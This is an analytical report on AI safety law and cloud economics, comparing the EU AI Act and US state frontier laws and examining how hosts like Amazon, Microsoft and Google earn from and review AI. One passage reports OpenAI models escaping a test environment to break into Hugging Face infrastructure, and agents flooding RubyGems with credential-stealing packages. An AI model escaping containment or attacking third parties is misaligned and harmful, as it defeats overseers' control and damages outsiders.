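# Do Commercial Incentives Produce AI Safety Work Beyond What the Law Requires?

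## What counts as safety work beyond what the law requires?

Cloud providers rent out computing power and sell access to AI models that run on their machines, including models made by other firms. The best known are Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. These companies also sell filters and testing tools to their customers, run compliance programmes, and employ staff to review AI products for possible harm. The law requires some of this work. They do the rest by choice, and people disagree about how much of it commercial pressure alone would sustain. To settle that, we need to know what the law requires of each company, and as of December 2026 those duties differ considerably.

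### Three companies behind one answer

Suppose a German bank wants an assistant on its website to answer customers' questions about cards, transfers and fees. Training its own language model would cost far more than the assistant could save, so the bank opens an account with a cloud provider and picks a model from the provider's catalogue, which lists models from many developers. Every answer then depends on three companies: the bank, the cloud provider and the model's developer.

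The model developer trained the model, which determined most of what it can do and what it refuses to do. The cloud provider, or host, runs the model in its data centres. It chooses which models to offer and who may buy access, and it can offer a guardrail, which is software outside the model that blocks inputs and outputs that break set rules. The bank, as the deployer, writes the assistant's instructions, connects it to account data and decides what it may do without a human watching.

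*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) divides such AI supply chains more finely, into six kinds of participant, and points out that one company can hold several roles. Google, for instance, trains the Gemini models, hosts them beside other developers' models and builds them into its own products. The overlap matters legally because a company can have extensive duties as a developer and almost none as a host. It also makes blame harder to assign, a problem the paper calls dispersed responsibility. If the bank's assistant promises a free transfer and the bank then charges for it, the cause may lie in the model's training, in the bank's instructions or in a guardrail that nobody switched on.

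### Everyday harms and catastrophic ones

Responsible-AI work usually means a company's reviews, standards, staff and tools for preventing harms such as bias, toxic output, privacy loss and misuse. At the bank, it would include checking that the assistant serves customers with poor German as well as it serves everyone else, and that it never reveals one customer's balance to another. AI safety work aims to prevent serious harm, including large-scale misuse and loss of human control over AI. For example, a developer might test whether its model would help someone build a biological weapon or tries to evade monitoring.

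Legislators have drawn much the same line. A recital in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the EU's AI Act, lists the risks behind the Act's rules for high-risk AI: bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor robustness or accuracy, vulnerability to attack and lack of transparency. California's SB 53, reproduced in the AGORA archive as *California SB 53* (2025), deals instead with "catastrophic risk", which covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The model must also have contributed by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

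The two kinds of work overlap. The same guardrail can block both insults and bomb recipes, and the engineers who protect customer data often protect the model too. But the two face different commercial pressures. If a model gives rude or biased replies, the bank using it will notice, and so will the bank's customers, who can leave. The victims of a large cyberattack would mostly have no relationship with the bank, the cloud provider or the developer. A cloud provider could therefore run an excellent responsible-AI programme while doing hardly any safety work, so the size of the programme would be poor evidence of how much safety work it does.

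### The legal minimum in December 2026

The EU's AI Act distinguishes a model, the trained core, from a system, which is a model set up for some use. Article 53 (available on EUR-Lex) requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, inform the firms that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Article 55 adds duties for models "with systemic risk", which the Act presumes to include any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Their developers must test them, including by simulated attack, reduce the risks, secure the model and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025, but developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026.

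A Code of Practice sets out one way to meet these duties, and signing it is voluntary. The European Union's amending regulation describes such codes as having "limited legal effect" and says they grant no presumption of conformity, although developers may rely on an approved code to show compliance. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, an analysis from the legal research institute LawAI, reports that the Commission has nevertheless indicated that it will focus its enforcement on whether signatories keep to the code, and that they can count on "increased trust".

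The Act's rules for high-risk uses were due to start in August 2026. Technical standards and national authorities were not ready, and the amendment moved the start to 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The list includes credit assessment, as the National Law Review notes.

In the United States, three states impose these duties. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. It requires frontier developers to publish a short transparency report with each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. A large frontier developer, which together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, must also publish and comply with a frontier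 AI framework that describes how it tests for dangerous capabilities and what it does when it finds them. New York's RAISE Act, as amended by the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies the thresholds and most of the duties but shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, follows the same pattern and adds a yearly audit by an independent third party.

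| Law and start date | Model developer | Cloud provider that only hosts | Deployer, such as the bank | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models: since August 2025 | Documentation, copyright policy, training-data summary; with systemic risk (presumed above 10²⁵ operations), also testing, risk reduction, security, incident reports | None | None | €15 million or 3% of world turnover, whichever is higher |
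| EU AI Act, high-risk uses: 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Written agreement to give the system's maker information and technical access | The same, where its service forms part of the system | Human oversight and monitoring; if it also makes the system, risk management and documentation | As above |
| California SB 53: since 1 January 2026 | Above 10²⁶ operations: transparency and incident reports; above $500 million revenue, also a framework | None | None | $1 million per violation |
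| New York RAISE Act: 1 January 2027 | As in California, with 72-hour reports and, for large developers, a disclosure statement | None | None | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315: 1 January 2027; framework and audits 1 January 2028 | As in New York, plus a yearly audit of large developers | None | None | $1 million, then $3 million |

The American fines are small. A first violation costs a large developer at most $1 million, or 0.2 per cent of the minimum revenue that brings it under the rule, and California's penalty clause does not apply to smaller frontier developers. New York had planned fines of $10 million and $30 million before its legislature cut both by 90 per cent, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* reports that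 Illinois adopted the same reduced amounts. Because the fines are so small, developers that comply must be doing so partly for other reasons.

A company that only hosts another firm's model has very few duties under any of these statutes. All three state laws assign duties based on who trained the model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only use, deploy, license or host other developers' models are not frontier developers under New York's law. The definitions in California and Illinois have the same effect. A host therefore has no duty under these laws to test a model for catastrophic risk before listing it, to publish a framework or to report a critical safety incident, even one that occurs on its own machines. In the EU, the general-purpose duties fall on the company that develops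 a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name. A company that sells someone else's model under that developer's name does not take on those duties. Cloud providers that train their own models have the developer's duties for those models once they cross the thresholds.

The pure host's remaining duties are mostly contractual or come from general law. From December 2027, if the bank uses its system to assess loan applicants, Article 25 of the AI Act will require the host to agree in writing with the bank on the information and technical access it will provide. The 2026 amendment added a fine for breaching that duty. A host that resells a finished high-risk system may count as a distributor and have to make some checks. Outside AI law, *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) lists older obligations on firms that supply computing power,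 including rules on child sexual abuse material, data protection and terrorist content.

Heim and colleagues went much further, arguing that cloud firms should keep records of large AI workloads, verify what customers do and cut off those who break the rules. Their proposal covered raw computing power, not access to ready-made models. Their main example of a first step was Executive Order 14110, which would have required American cloud firms to run know-your-customer checks to identify foreign buyers. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

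EU law probably treats the bank as the provider of an AI system as well as a deployer, because it offers the assistant under its own name. Since August 2026 the bank has had to make sure that customers know they are talking to a machine. It must also take steps to support its staff's understanding of AI, although the amended Act no longer requires any particular level. Since 2 December 2026, the duty to mark machine-generated text as such has also applied to assistants that were already on the market. Answering ordinary questions about fees does not make the assistant high-risk, but using it for loan decisions would.

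### Why the boundary is hard to see

Any count of voluntary safety measures has to specify a date, because laws often require what developers already do. SB 53 opens with a finding that the major developers had already "voluntarily established" frontier AI frameworks as an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough. The New York legislature adopted nearly the same sentence. A framework published in 2024 went beyond the law at the time, but the same document, unchanged, became ordinary compliance when SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026.

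Companies also prepare for laws they expect to take effect. A host that drew up bias documentation in early 2026 may have done so out of conviction, or because it expected its customers to need the documentation that August. The EU's postponement offers a rough way to distinguish these motives, because it leaves the rules on sensitive uses enacted but not binding for sixteen months, until December 2027. A firm that paused its preparations when the delay came through has shown that it was preparing for the law. Continuing to prepare is weaker evidence of conviction, since the firm may still be working toward the new date.

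Safety work that exceeds the law in one place may also be required somewhere else. It is often cheaper to run one process everywhere than a different one in each state, so firms adopt the strictest rule throughout. For example, a developer that builds a single reporting procedure to meet New York's rule may report an incident to California within three days, twelve days before California's deadline. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three state laws together amount to a de facto national standard. The EU's AI Act reaches further, applying to companies anywhere in the world that place AI on the Union's market, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains. A customer in Brazil may therefore receive safety documentation that was produced to comply with EU law and that no Brazilian law requires.

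Once a company voluntarily makes a safety promise, whether in a sales brochure or a public pledge, the law may require it to keep that promise. SB 53 lets California's attorney general seek a penalty from a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework, even where that framework is stricter than it needed to be. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act also forbids deceptive business practices in the United States, so a cloud provider that advertises a safeguard it does not run risks a case. An awkward side effect is that a cautious lawyer will advise promising less.

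Sometimes even specialists cannot say what the law requires. In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI told the public and the EU's AI Office. LawAI shows that it is unclear whether OpenAI had to do so. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident includes "serious harm to property", which appears to mean physical objects, and no physical objects were damaged. The Commission's non-binding guidelines extend the definition to serious cybersecurity breaches. OpenAI went beyond the law only if the narrower definition applies; otherwise it did the minimum. It did not report an earlier incident, in May, when its agents flooded the RubyGems software registry with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials.

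California's rules are no clearer in such cases. Three of SB 53's four categories of reportable incident require physical harm or damage on a catastrophic scale, and LawAI expects that those three will often not cover an AI agent that escapes and then carries out a cyberattack. The governor has ordered recommendations for amending the definition of a reportable incident.

One company's optional product can also be another's means of compliance. Since 2 December 2026 the EU has banned AI systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers general-purpose image tools if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. The regulation mentions runtime guardrails and content filters among the safeguards that could qualify. No rule obliges a host to sell guardrails, but its customers may need them to comply and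 will pay for them. That makes guardrails look more like a product the law created demand for than a voluntary contribution to public safety.

The legal minimum can also fall. A presidential executive order directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome" national standard, and Davis Wright Tremaine regards the New York and California laws as prime targets. The laws' thresholds could also become less effective without federal action. LawAI expects more efficient training methods to produce models that are trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations but outperform today's frontier models. The state rules on frontier models would not cover them.

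### A test for going beyond the law

Given all this, a company's own description of a measure as voluntary settles nothing. Three questions do better.

1. Did any law, in force or enacted with a fixed start date, require the act anywhere the company sells?
2. Did the act cost the company anything, in money, delay or lost business?
3. Did the company keep it up once it became costly?

The definition leaves out motive because a company that exceeds the law to please customers or to keep regulators away has still exceeded it. Cost matters because a measure that pays for itself from the first day would probably exist whatever the law required, so it is little evidence of what the company would do when safety and profit conflict. Persistence matters because most commitments cost a company little until a rival offers the same service without the safeguard or a large customer asks for an exception.

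Suppose the bank's host adds a free filter for abusive language. No law requires the filter, but it costs little to run and the bank prefers a polite assistant anyway, so the measure is welcome but weak as evidence. Now suppose the host refuses to list a popular model because the model gave useful answers about making nerve agents, and the bank moves its account to a competitor that lists it. No statute in the table required the refusal, and the host lost a customer over it. If the host still doesn't list the model a year later, while the competitor has kept earning from it, the host meets all three criteria.

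Real cases are usually harder to classify. Companies rarely publish what a safety measure costs them, and a measure adopted last month hasn't had time to become expensive. When the law is uncertain, as it was when OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach, the fair answer to the first question is "unknown".

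## How does a cloud provider earn money from AI, and where does safety enter the accounts?

A cloud provider earns money from AI by charging for each use of the models it hosts, renting computing power to the companies that train them, and owning part of some of those companies. Safety work can bring in revenue, protect it or put it at risk, and a provider's willingness to do the work depends a good deal on which it does.

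### What the host earns from the bank

When a customer asks the bank's assistant about a transfer fee, the assistant sends text to the hosted model and gets text back. The host bills the bank for both by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. Prices vary widely between models. *Amazon Bedrock*, the AWS service that sells hosted models, has listed Claude Sonnet 5, from the developer Anthropic, at $3 per million tokens sent and $15 per million received since September 2026. It lists Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, at 4 cents and 8 cents for the same amounts.

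If another company made the model, the cloud provider keeps only part of the money. According to a Reuters report on Anthropic's draft prospectus, retold by 龙 in *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, Anthropic made about $2.16 billion of its 2025 sales through Amazon's and Google's clouds and paid them about $351 million, or 16 per cent of those sales. Cloud marketplaces brought in 48 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 per cent in 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026).

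### What the host earns from the developer

The sums are much larger on the developer's side. Developers need vast amounts of computing power to train and run their models, and they rent most of it. Anthropic's compute costs equalled 58 per cent of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 (Dina 2026, *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*). Anthropic has also promised three cloud providers minimum payments for years ahead, whether or not it uses the capacity. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean 2026) lists these commitments from the company's amended share-sale filing of 2 November.

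| Host | Minimum Anthropic must spend | Until | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | July 2033 | $16.5 billion |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | April 2036 | $11.0 billion |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | June 2033 | $6.7 billion |

If Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it pays the difference. It can cancel a contract only if the supplier seriously breaches it and doesn't fix the breach. It can also drop any capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver.

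Cloud providers also invest in the AI developers they host. The best source on the inner workings of these deals is *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report by the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law. The agency ordered five companies to hand over internal documents on three partnerships: Microsoft with OpenAI, and both Amazon and Google with Anthropic. By early 2025, Microsoft had reportedly invested $13.75 billion, Amazon $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion. In return they received equity or a right to profits, and in several cases a share of the developer's revenue. Press reports suggest that this share included revenue from the developer's direct sales to its own customers.

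Much of the invested money came back to the cloud providers, because the contracts required developers to spend a large part of it on the investor's own cloud. The FTC's staff call this "circular spending". One provider reasoned internally that it faced little risk, because it could resell the machines or use them itself if its partner ran out of money.

Some of the FTC's details are out of date. For example, Microsoft was then OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, but Amazon now sells OpenAI's models on Bedrock. The basic structure remains, on a larger scale. Amazon listed its investment in Anthropic at $18 billion in its latest quarterly report, according to EconoTimes. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) describes a further $15 billion that Amazon will provide in stages as Anthropic reaches computing-capacity milestones under their commercial agreements. Google bought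 about $10 billion of shares in March 2026 and has offered up to $20 billion more on conditions that include revenue targets.

The contracts cap Amazon's ownership at 12 per cent and Google's at 14.99 per cent, though each company can waive its own cap. Amazon is probably close to its limit, since the cap prevented some of its loans from converting into shares. In June, Fortune (2026) put Anthropic's most recent valuation at $965 billion, so a 12 per cent stake would be worth about $116 billion. A 1 per cent fall in that valuation would cost Amazon more than three times what Amazon and Google together earned from reselling Anthropic's models in 2025. Amazon therefore has far more at stake in Anthropic as an investment and a tenant than as a supplier of models to customers like the bank.

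### Four places where safety appears

Safety work is a cost. Reviewers draw salaries, tests use chips that could be serving customers, and a review can delay a launch. The delay may well matter more than the salaries. The FTC found at least one contract under which the developer could not release a new model on its own service before launching it on its partner's cloud. One host said its core request was to get new models at the same time as the developer's own customers. A host that negotiated same-day access and then spent six weeks on its own tests would lose the benefit of that access and lose orders to a rival host.

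Minimum payments make delaying a release expensive for the developer as well. Anthropic's commitments to the three hosts average about $2.8 billion a month, and holding back a model for more testing doesn't reduce them. The hosts collect the minimum either way, so the contracts protect them from a developer's delays while increasing the pressure on the developer. Anthropic told investors that it must "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*).

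A company can choose to spend money on preventing any harm, including a cyberattack on people who have never heard of the host, even if no customer asks for it. But because no sale depends on this spending, it is at risk of being cut when budgets tighten. Anthropic's charter commits it to developing advanced AI responsibly, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as playing down the company's willingness to bear real costs for safety. This is one commentator's reading of a document written for investors, but it suggests what Anthropic thinks investors want to hear.

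Cloud providers can also sell safety as a product. Amazon sells filters that block abusive content, personal information and topics the customer chooses to ban, as well as a check on whether an answer matches its source. These tools cover harms the customer wants to prevent, but not harms the customer causes, since a fraudster will not pay for a filter that blocks his own scam messages. The filters also don't measure whether the model behind them could help someone design a weapon.

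Some buyers won't purchase a service without safeguards. A hospital, for example, may refuse to send patient records to any service that cannot keep them private and in the right country. Microsoft used such safeguards to distinguish the OpenAI models it hosts from OpenAI's own service, and the FTC quotes it advertising private networking, a choice of region and "responsible AI content filtering". Amazon charges 20 per cent more for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in GovCloud, its separate region for US government work, than in its ordinary American regions. Some of that premium must cover the cost of running a separate region, but it shows that certain buyers will pay for assurance. They pay mostly to protect themselves against leaked records, outages and complaints from the people they serve, and a hospital has little reason to ask whether the same model could help a stranger attack a power station.

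Finally, safety work can prevent a loss, such as a fine, a lawsuit, a cancelled contract or a drop in the value of the host's shares in a developer. This gives the host a reason to prevent harms that investigators could trace to it and that would cost it money. The host has much less reason to prevent harms spread thinly over many people, or harms the public would blame on the developer or deployer. The incentive also stops growing once the damage is enough to bankrupt the host, because a company cannot lose more than it owns, even in a disaster that costs society ten times the company's value.

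### What filtering adds to a million requests

The price of a guardrail is one of the few safety costs that anyone can look up. Suppose the bank's assistant handles a million requests. Each one sends the model 2,000 characters, made up of the bank's instructions, an extract from its list of fees and the customer's question. Each answer runs to 1,000 characters. At roughly four characters per token, that makes 500 million tokens in and 250 million out, and with Claude Sonnet 5 the bank pays:

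500 × $3 + 250 × $15 = $5,250

Amazon charges for its filters by the text unit, which holds up to 1,000 characters. A request therefore uses two units on the way in and one on the way out, or three million units in all. The filter for abusive content costs $0.15 per 1,000 units:

3,000 × $0.15 = $450

This adds about 9 per cent to the bill. If the bank also wants to block certain topics ($0.15 per 1,000 units) and catch personal information ($0.10), the three filters together add $1,200, or 23 per cent. The charge is the same whichever model the bank chooses, so the percentage increase is largest for the cheapest models.

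| Model on Bedrock (US prices) | Model bill | With the content filter | With all three filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | $11,000 | +4% | +11% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (Anthropic) | $5,250 | +9% | +23% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | $773 | +58% | +155% |
| Gemma 3 4B (Google) | $40 | 12 times the bill | 31 times the bill |

The filter's $450 cost is trivial for a bank, and the filter pays for itself if it prevents more than $450 of losses in a million conversations. A single leaked account balance could easily cost more than that. A start-up running Gemma on a thin margin would find the filter harder to afford, because it raises a $40 bill to $490. If the harm would fall on outsiders, neither company saves money by preventing it unless a court or a customer makes the company pay.

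Amazon, as the host, has a good reason to promote filters. If it keeps 16 per cent of the Claude bill, the average rate that Amazon and Google earned in 2025, it makes $840 from the bank's million requests, not counting any fees Anthropic pays for computing power. Amazon also receives $450 for the content filter and shares none of it with a model developer. Running the filter costs Amazon something, but the sale still looks attractive. A filter sold at a profit is therefore poor evidence that a company is willing to sacrifice money for safety.

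In December 2024 Amazon cut the price of content filters by 80 per cent and of topic filters by 85 per cent (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails reduces pricing by up to 85%*, 2024). The cut implies an earlier content-filter price of $0.75 per 1,000 units, at which the bank would have paid $2,250. Microsoft also charged $0.75 per 1,000 text records when it launched its rival service in 2023 (Zarfati, *Introducing Azure AI Content Safety*, 2023). Competition between the hosts may have helped bring the price down. To the extent that it did, the market made this kind of safety more affordable without any law requiring it.

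Some safeguards cost nothing. Amazon gives away filters that block listed words or recognise fixed patterns, such as account number formats. Microsoft checks 5,000 text records a month free of charge, enough for about 1,700 requests of the bank's size. But Amazon's guardrails work only if the customer sets one up and, as AWS explains, refers to it when calling the model, and every filter in them is optional. Amazon has also begun to sell the parts separately through a newer interface, charging $0.07 for content filtering and $0.08 for detecting attempts to trick the model, so a customer worried only about rude replies can now save money by leaving out the detection.

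### A host that profits from what it should police

A host earns money on the number of tokens it processes, whatever its customers use them for. A million scam messages of the same length as the bank's conversations would also bring in $5,250. The host loses revenue when it suspends a customer or blocks a prompt before the model runs.

The conflict is weak with a small fraudster, because the host would keep only a few hundred dollars and risk an embarrassing news story. It is more serious with large accounts. Two customers each provided 12 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, according to 龙, which works out at about $550 million each. Any supplier would hesitate to suspend a customer of that size over suspected misuse, and would probably want far stronger evidence than for a small account.

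The other conflict comes from ownership. Suppose Amazon's staff found that a new Claude model gave attackers dangerous help. Refusing to list it would cost Amazon its cut of the sales and could reduce the value of its stake in Anthropic. It would also strain relations with Anthropic, which has promised Amazon $110 billion. Anthropic warned in its draft prospectus that depending on a few partners could create conflicts of interest, although its concern was access to computing power and how hosts promote its models.

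Ownership doesn't give the hosts formal control. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of non-voting shares held mainly by strategic business partners. Any influence the hosts have comes through their contracts. The FTC found that some partnerships gave the host a right to be consulted, advance notice of important decisions, or access to the developer's models and methods. A host could use such access to examine a model far more closely than an ordinary reseller could. In the documents the FTC describes, hosts used their access to build their own models, plan data centres and follow a partner's sales, but the agency was studying competition and had no particular reason to look for safety reviews.

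Amazon's stake in Anthropic could also lose value in a disaster, so Amazon has a reason to help Anthropic avoid one, but also a reason to keep a near miss quiet. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also train models that compete with those they host. An investor may be too lenient with a partner's model and a competitor may be too strict with it, and the same company is often both. An outsider who knows only that a host approved or rejected a model can't tell which motive led to the decision.

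The usual reply is that a large host has more reputation at stake than a small developer. A start-up with one model and little money can take risks because its founders can close the company and start again if the model causes a scandal. Amazon can't do that, because its cloud business had a backlog of about $578 billion in signed contracts at the end of September 2026, and Anthropic's minimum commitment accounted for 19 per cent of it. If an unsafe model from an obscure developer made customers distrust Bedrock, the damage could spread to business worth many times what the model would bring in.

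This argument is good where customers would blame the host, as they would if its own systems leaked their data, but weaker where they would blame the developer whose name is on the model. It also assumes that disappointed customers can leave.

### Why customers stay

Leaving a cloud provider is slow and expensive, most of all for developers. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move its services to Microsoft's cloud, and changes to its public code suggest that it was still moving them 17 months later. The FTC describes both contractual barriers to leaving, such as spending commitments and exclusivity clauses, and technical ones. A developer that has written software for one company's AI chips must rewrite part of it to use another's. When the FTC reported in January 2025, Amazon and Google each offered their own chips only through their own clouds, so changing clouds could mean changing chips too.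 That barrier has since weakened for Google's chips. Zinner notes that Google is not the only provider due to supply Anthropic with them from 2028.

The bank's position is easier in that it can replace one model with another on the same cloud fairly cheaply and keep using its guardrail, which gives it some power over developers. Kahn reports that many of Anthropic's customers can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice, and about 80 per cent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by use. A developer whose model embarrasses the bank could lose the bank as a customer within days.

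The bank has much less power over the host. To change clouds, it would have to move its data, rebuild its access controls and set up new guardrails, because the ones it configured are part of its current provider's service. So a safety tool can make customers more dependent on the company that sells it.

Suppose moving to another host would cost the bank $200,000. At a million requests a month, the bank pays about $68,000 a year for Claude and the content filter, so the move would cost nearly three years' worth of bills. If a rival host offered better safeguards at the same price, the bank would gain by moving only if it valued the improvement at more than $200,000 over the life of the system. The present host can therefore let its safeguards fall behind by roughly that much before the bank can credibly threaten to leave. New customers have nothing to move and can choose more freely, so hosts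 have most reason to compete on safety while a buyer is still deciding.

Developers are also trying to make it harder for their own customers to leave. Anthropic has been offering businesses cheaper tokens in exchange for minimum spending over several years, under contracts they cannot cancel. A customer that accepts cannot leave over a safety failure unless the contract includes an exception for it.

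## What responsible-AI work do cloud providers do, and how much of it is required?

Microsoft, Amazon and Google each run a company-wide programme that sets rules for AI products, reviews the products before launch and simulates attacks on them to find weaknesses. The law now requires some of this work, mainly documentation for general-purpose models and safety tests for the largest ones. Most routine reviews go beyond what AI statutes now in force require, although much of this reviewing also helps the companies close sales or prepare for legal duties that start later.

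### Who can stop a launch

Microsoft first wrote its internal rulebook, the Responsible AI Standard, in 2019. According to the company's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026), a Responsible AI Council led by president Brad Smith and chief technology officer Kevin Scott meets quarterly to oversee the responsible-AI programme, and an Office of Responsible AI develops policy and runs the central reviews. Each part of the business also has a vice president on the Council and "champions" who advise product teams. The champions also review the impact assessments that teams complete, according to *Responsible AI*, Microsoft's account of how it governs its own IT projects. The first reviewer of a project may therefore work in the same division as the people who want to launch it.

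Generative AI products then go to experts from the wider responsible-AI staff. A smaller number of products get a stricter check, called a Sensitive Uses review, because their foreseeable use or misuse could change someone's legal status or life chances, cause serious injury or restrict human rights. A tool that decides which patients get care first would qualify. Reviewers can add requirements to those in the Standard, and Microsoft bans some "restricted" uses. For other uses, Microsoft's chapter on release decisions doesn't identify who makes the final decision when a reviewer objects and the product team wants to go ahead.

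Amazon is more explicit about who can stop a launch, at least for its own most capable models. Its 2025 Frontier Model Safety Framework sets thresholds for three dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. If a model crosses a threshold, the team testing it must tell the senior vice president in charge of developing the model, the chief security officer and the company's lawyers. Senior leaders then approve the safeguards and make a "go/no-go decision". But one of the first people told is the executive whose team built the model, and nobody outside Amazon takes part in the decision.

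Google's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a Launch Review forum inside Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, that approves model releases. Central risk reviewers and several other forums handle the many applications built on those models. Google's voluntary filing in April 2025 with the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, described a different body, DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council, whose decisions "inform releases". Approving releases is a stronger power than informing them, but Google doesn't publish how often the forum has refused one.

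| | Microsoft | Amazon | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main rules | Responsible AI Standard; Frontier Governance Framework | Company-wide requirements; Frontier Model Safety Framework | AI Principles; Frontier Safety Framework |
| Reviewers before launch | Champions, central experts, Sensitive Uses team | Testing team, outside specialists, senior leaders | DeepMind's forum for models; central risk reviewers for applications |
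| Who can stop a launch | Not named, except that restricted uses can't proceed | Senior leaders, for frontier models | DeepMind's forum, for models |
| What it publishes | Yearly report, framework, documentation for models and products | Framework, service cards, some test results | Yearly report, framework, model cards, some test results |

Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) examined the safety frameworks of five developers, including Google DeepMind. It found that the frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, clear decision authority and independent audits, although the companies had added detail to them as American and European deadlines approached. Unclear authority matters most when a launch is valuable and the evidence of danger is ambiguous, because an executive can then overrule a reviewer without breaking any written rule.

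### What Microsoft's numbers measure

Microsoft reports that it reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features in the year to June 2026, about ten every working day, and more than 450 sensitive uses. Its *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) counted just over 1,300 generative AI cases in 2024, so the total has nearly doubled. The company was also launching far more AI features, so the increase doesn't show that each one gets more scrutiny.

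Some of the reviews Microsoft counts may involve less scrutiny than others. Employees now answer a few factual questions about a product, and software assigns requirements based on its risk. This is sensible, because a minor feature needs less scrutiny than a medical tool, but it means the total includes both quick checks and long investigations. Microsoft also uses the word "review" loosely. Its summary counts 2,500 reviews, while its chapter on releases counts 2,500 cases that teams "submitted to receive guidance from experts".

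The process does change products. When testers gave voice recordings to Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, it inferred personal traits such as the speaker's region of origin in 27 per cent of test prompts. Microsoft cut that to 0.4 per cent by adding an instruction not to infer such traits. Before releasing the image generator MAI-Image-1, staff made its child-safety filter more sensitive, knowing that it would also block some harmless pictures. That was a small but real sacrifice, since users dislike tools that refuse ordinary requests. However, Microsoft chose these examples, and all seven case studies in the release chapters of the two reports end with a launch.

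Fewer products undergo the most demanding tests. Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks products and works independently of the teams that build them, carried out more than 100 operations in 2025, up from 67 in 2024. A similar team at Google, which tests for harmful content, completed over 350 exercises in 2025. An exercise may be much smaller than an operation, so these counts don't show which company is more careful.

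About 30 per cent of Microsoft's sensitive-use cases, or some 135, came from staff who build systems for particular customers. Nearly 21 per cent of those systems were for healthcare and the life sciences, and 10 per cent were for financial services. Microsoft conducts these reviews because a customer wants a system built. A hospital is more likely to sign a contract if its supplier can explain how it will protect patients, so the review helps Microsoft win business as well as prevent harm. If Microsoft sells more custom AI to hospitals and banks, its reviewers will probably see more such cases, whatever the law requires.

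The same commercial pressure also makes it harder for reviewers to refuse, because objecting to a hospital's custom system puts a specific contract at risk, whereas objecting to a feature in Word delays a colleague's launch. Microsoft doesn't report how the cases ended, so we can't tell from the 30 per cent figure which effect is stronger. Sales may also have influenced the other 70 per cent, since Microsoft sells its standard products too.

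Whether this review applied to the German bank would depend on who built its system. If Microsoft's engineers built the bank a system to screen loan applicants, it would go to Sensitive Uses review, because a refused loan can change someone's prospects. If the bank's own programmers built the same system from a model in Microsoft's catalogue, it would not, even though applicants would face the same risk, because the review covers systems that Microsoft itself develops or deploys. The bank would have only the code of conduct in its contract, which requires practices such as human oversight and forbids harmful uses, and would have to apply those rules itself.

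### A rulebook written with the law in view

Microsoft rewrote the Standard over the past year. According to Microsoft, the work involved more than 80 employees from over 30 teams and a review of more than 100 enacted and proposed laws. The new version has one chapter for AI that Microsoft develops and another for AI applications that it takes from other companies, similar to the EU's distinction between providers and deployers. Some requirements always apply, while others, which Microsoft can update separately, cover only particular cases, such as frontier models or chatbots that hold long personal conversations. *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026), Microsoft's post announcing the report, lists changing regulation among the reasons for the rewrite.

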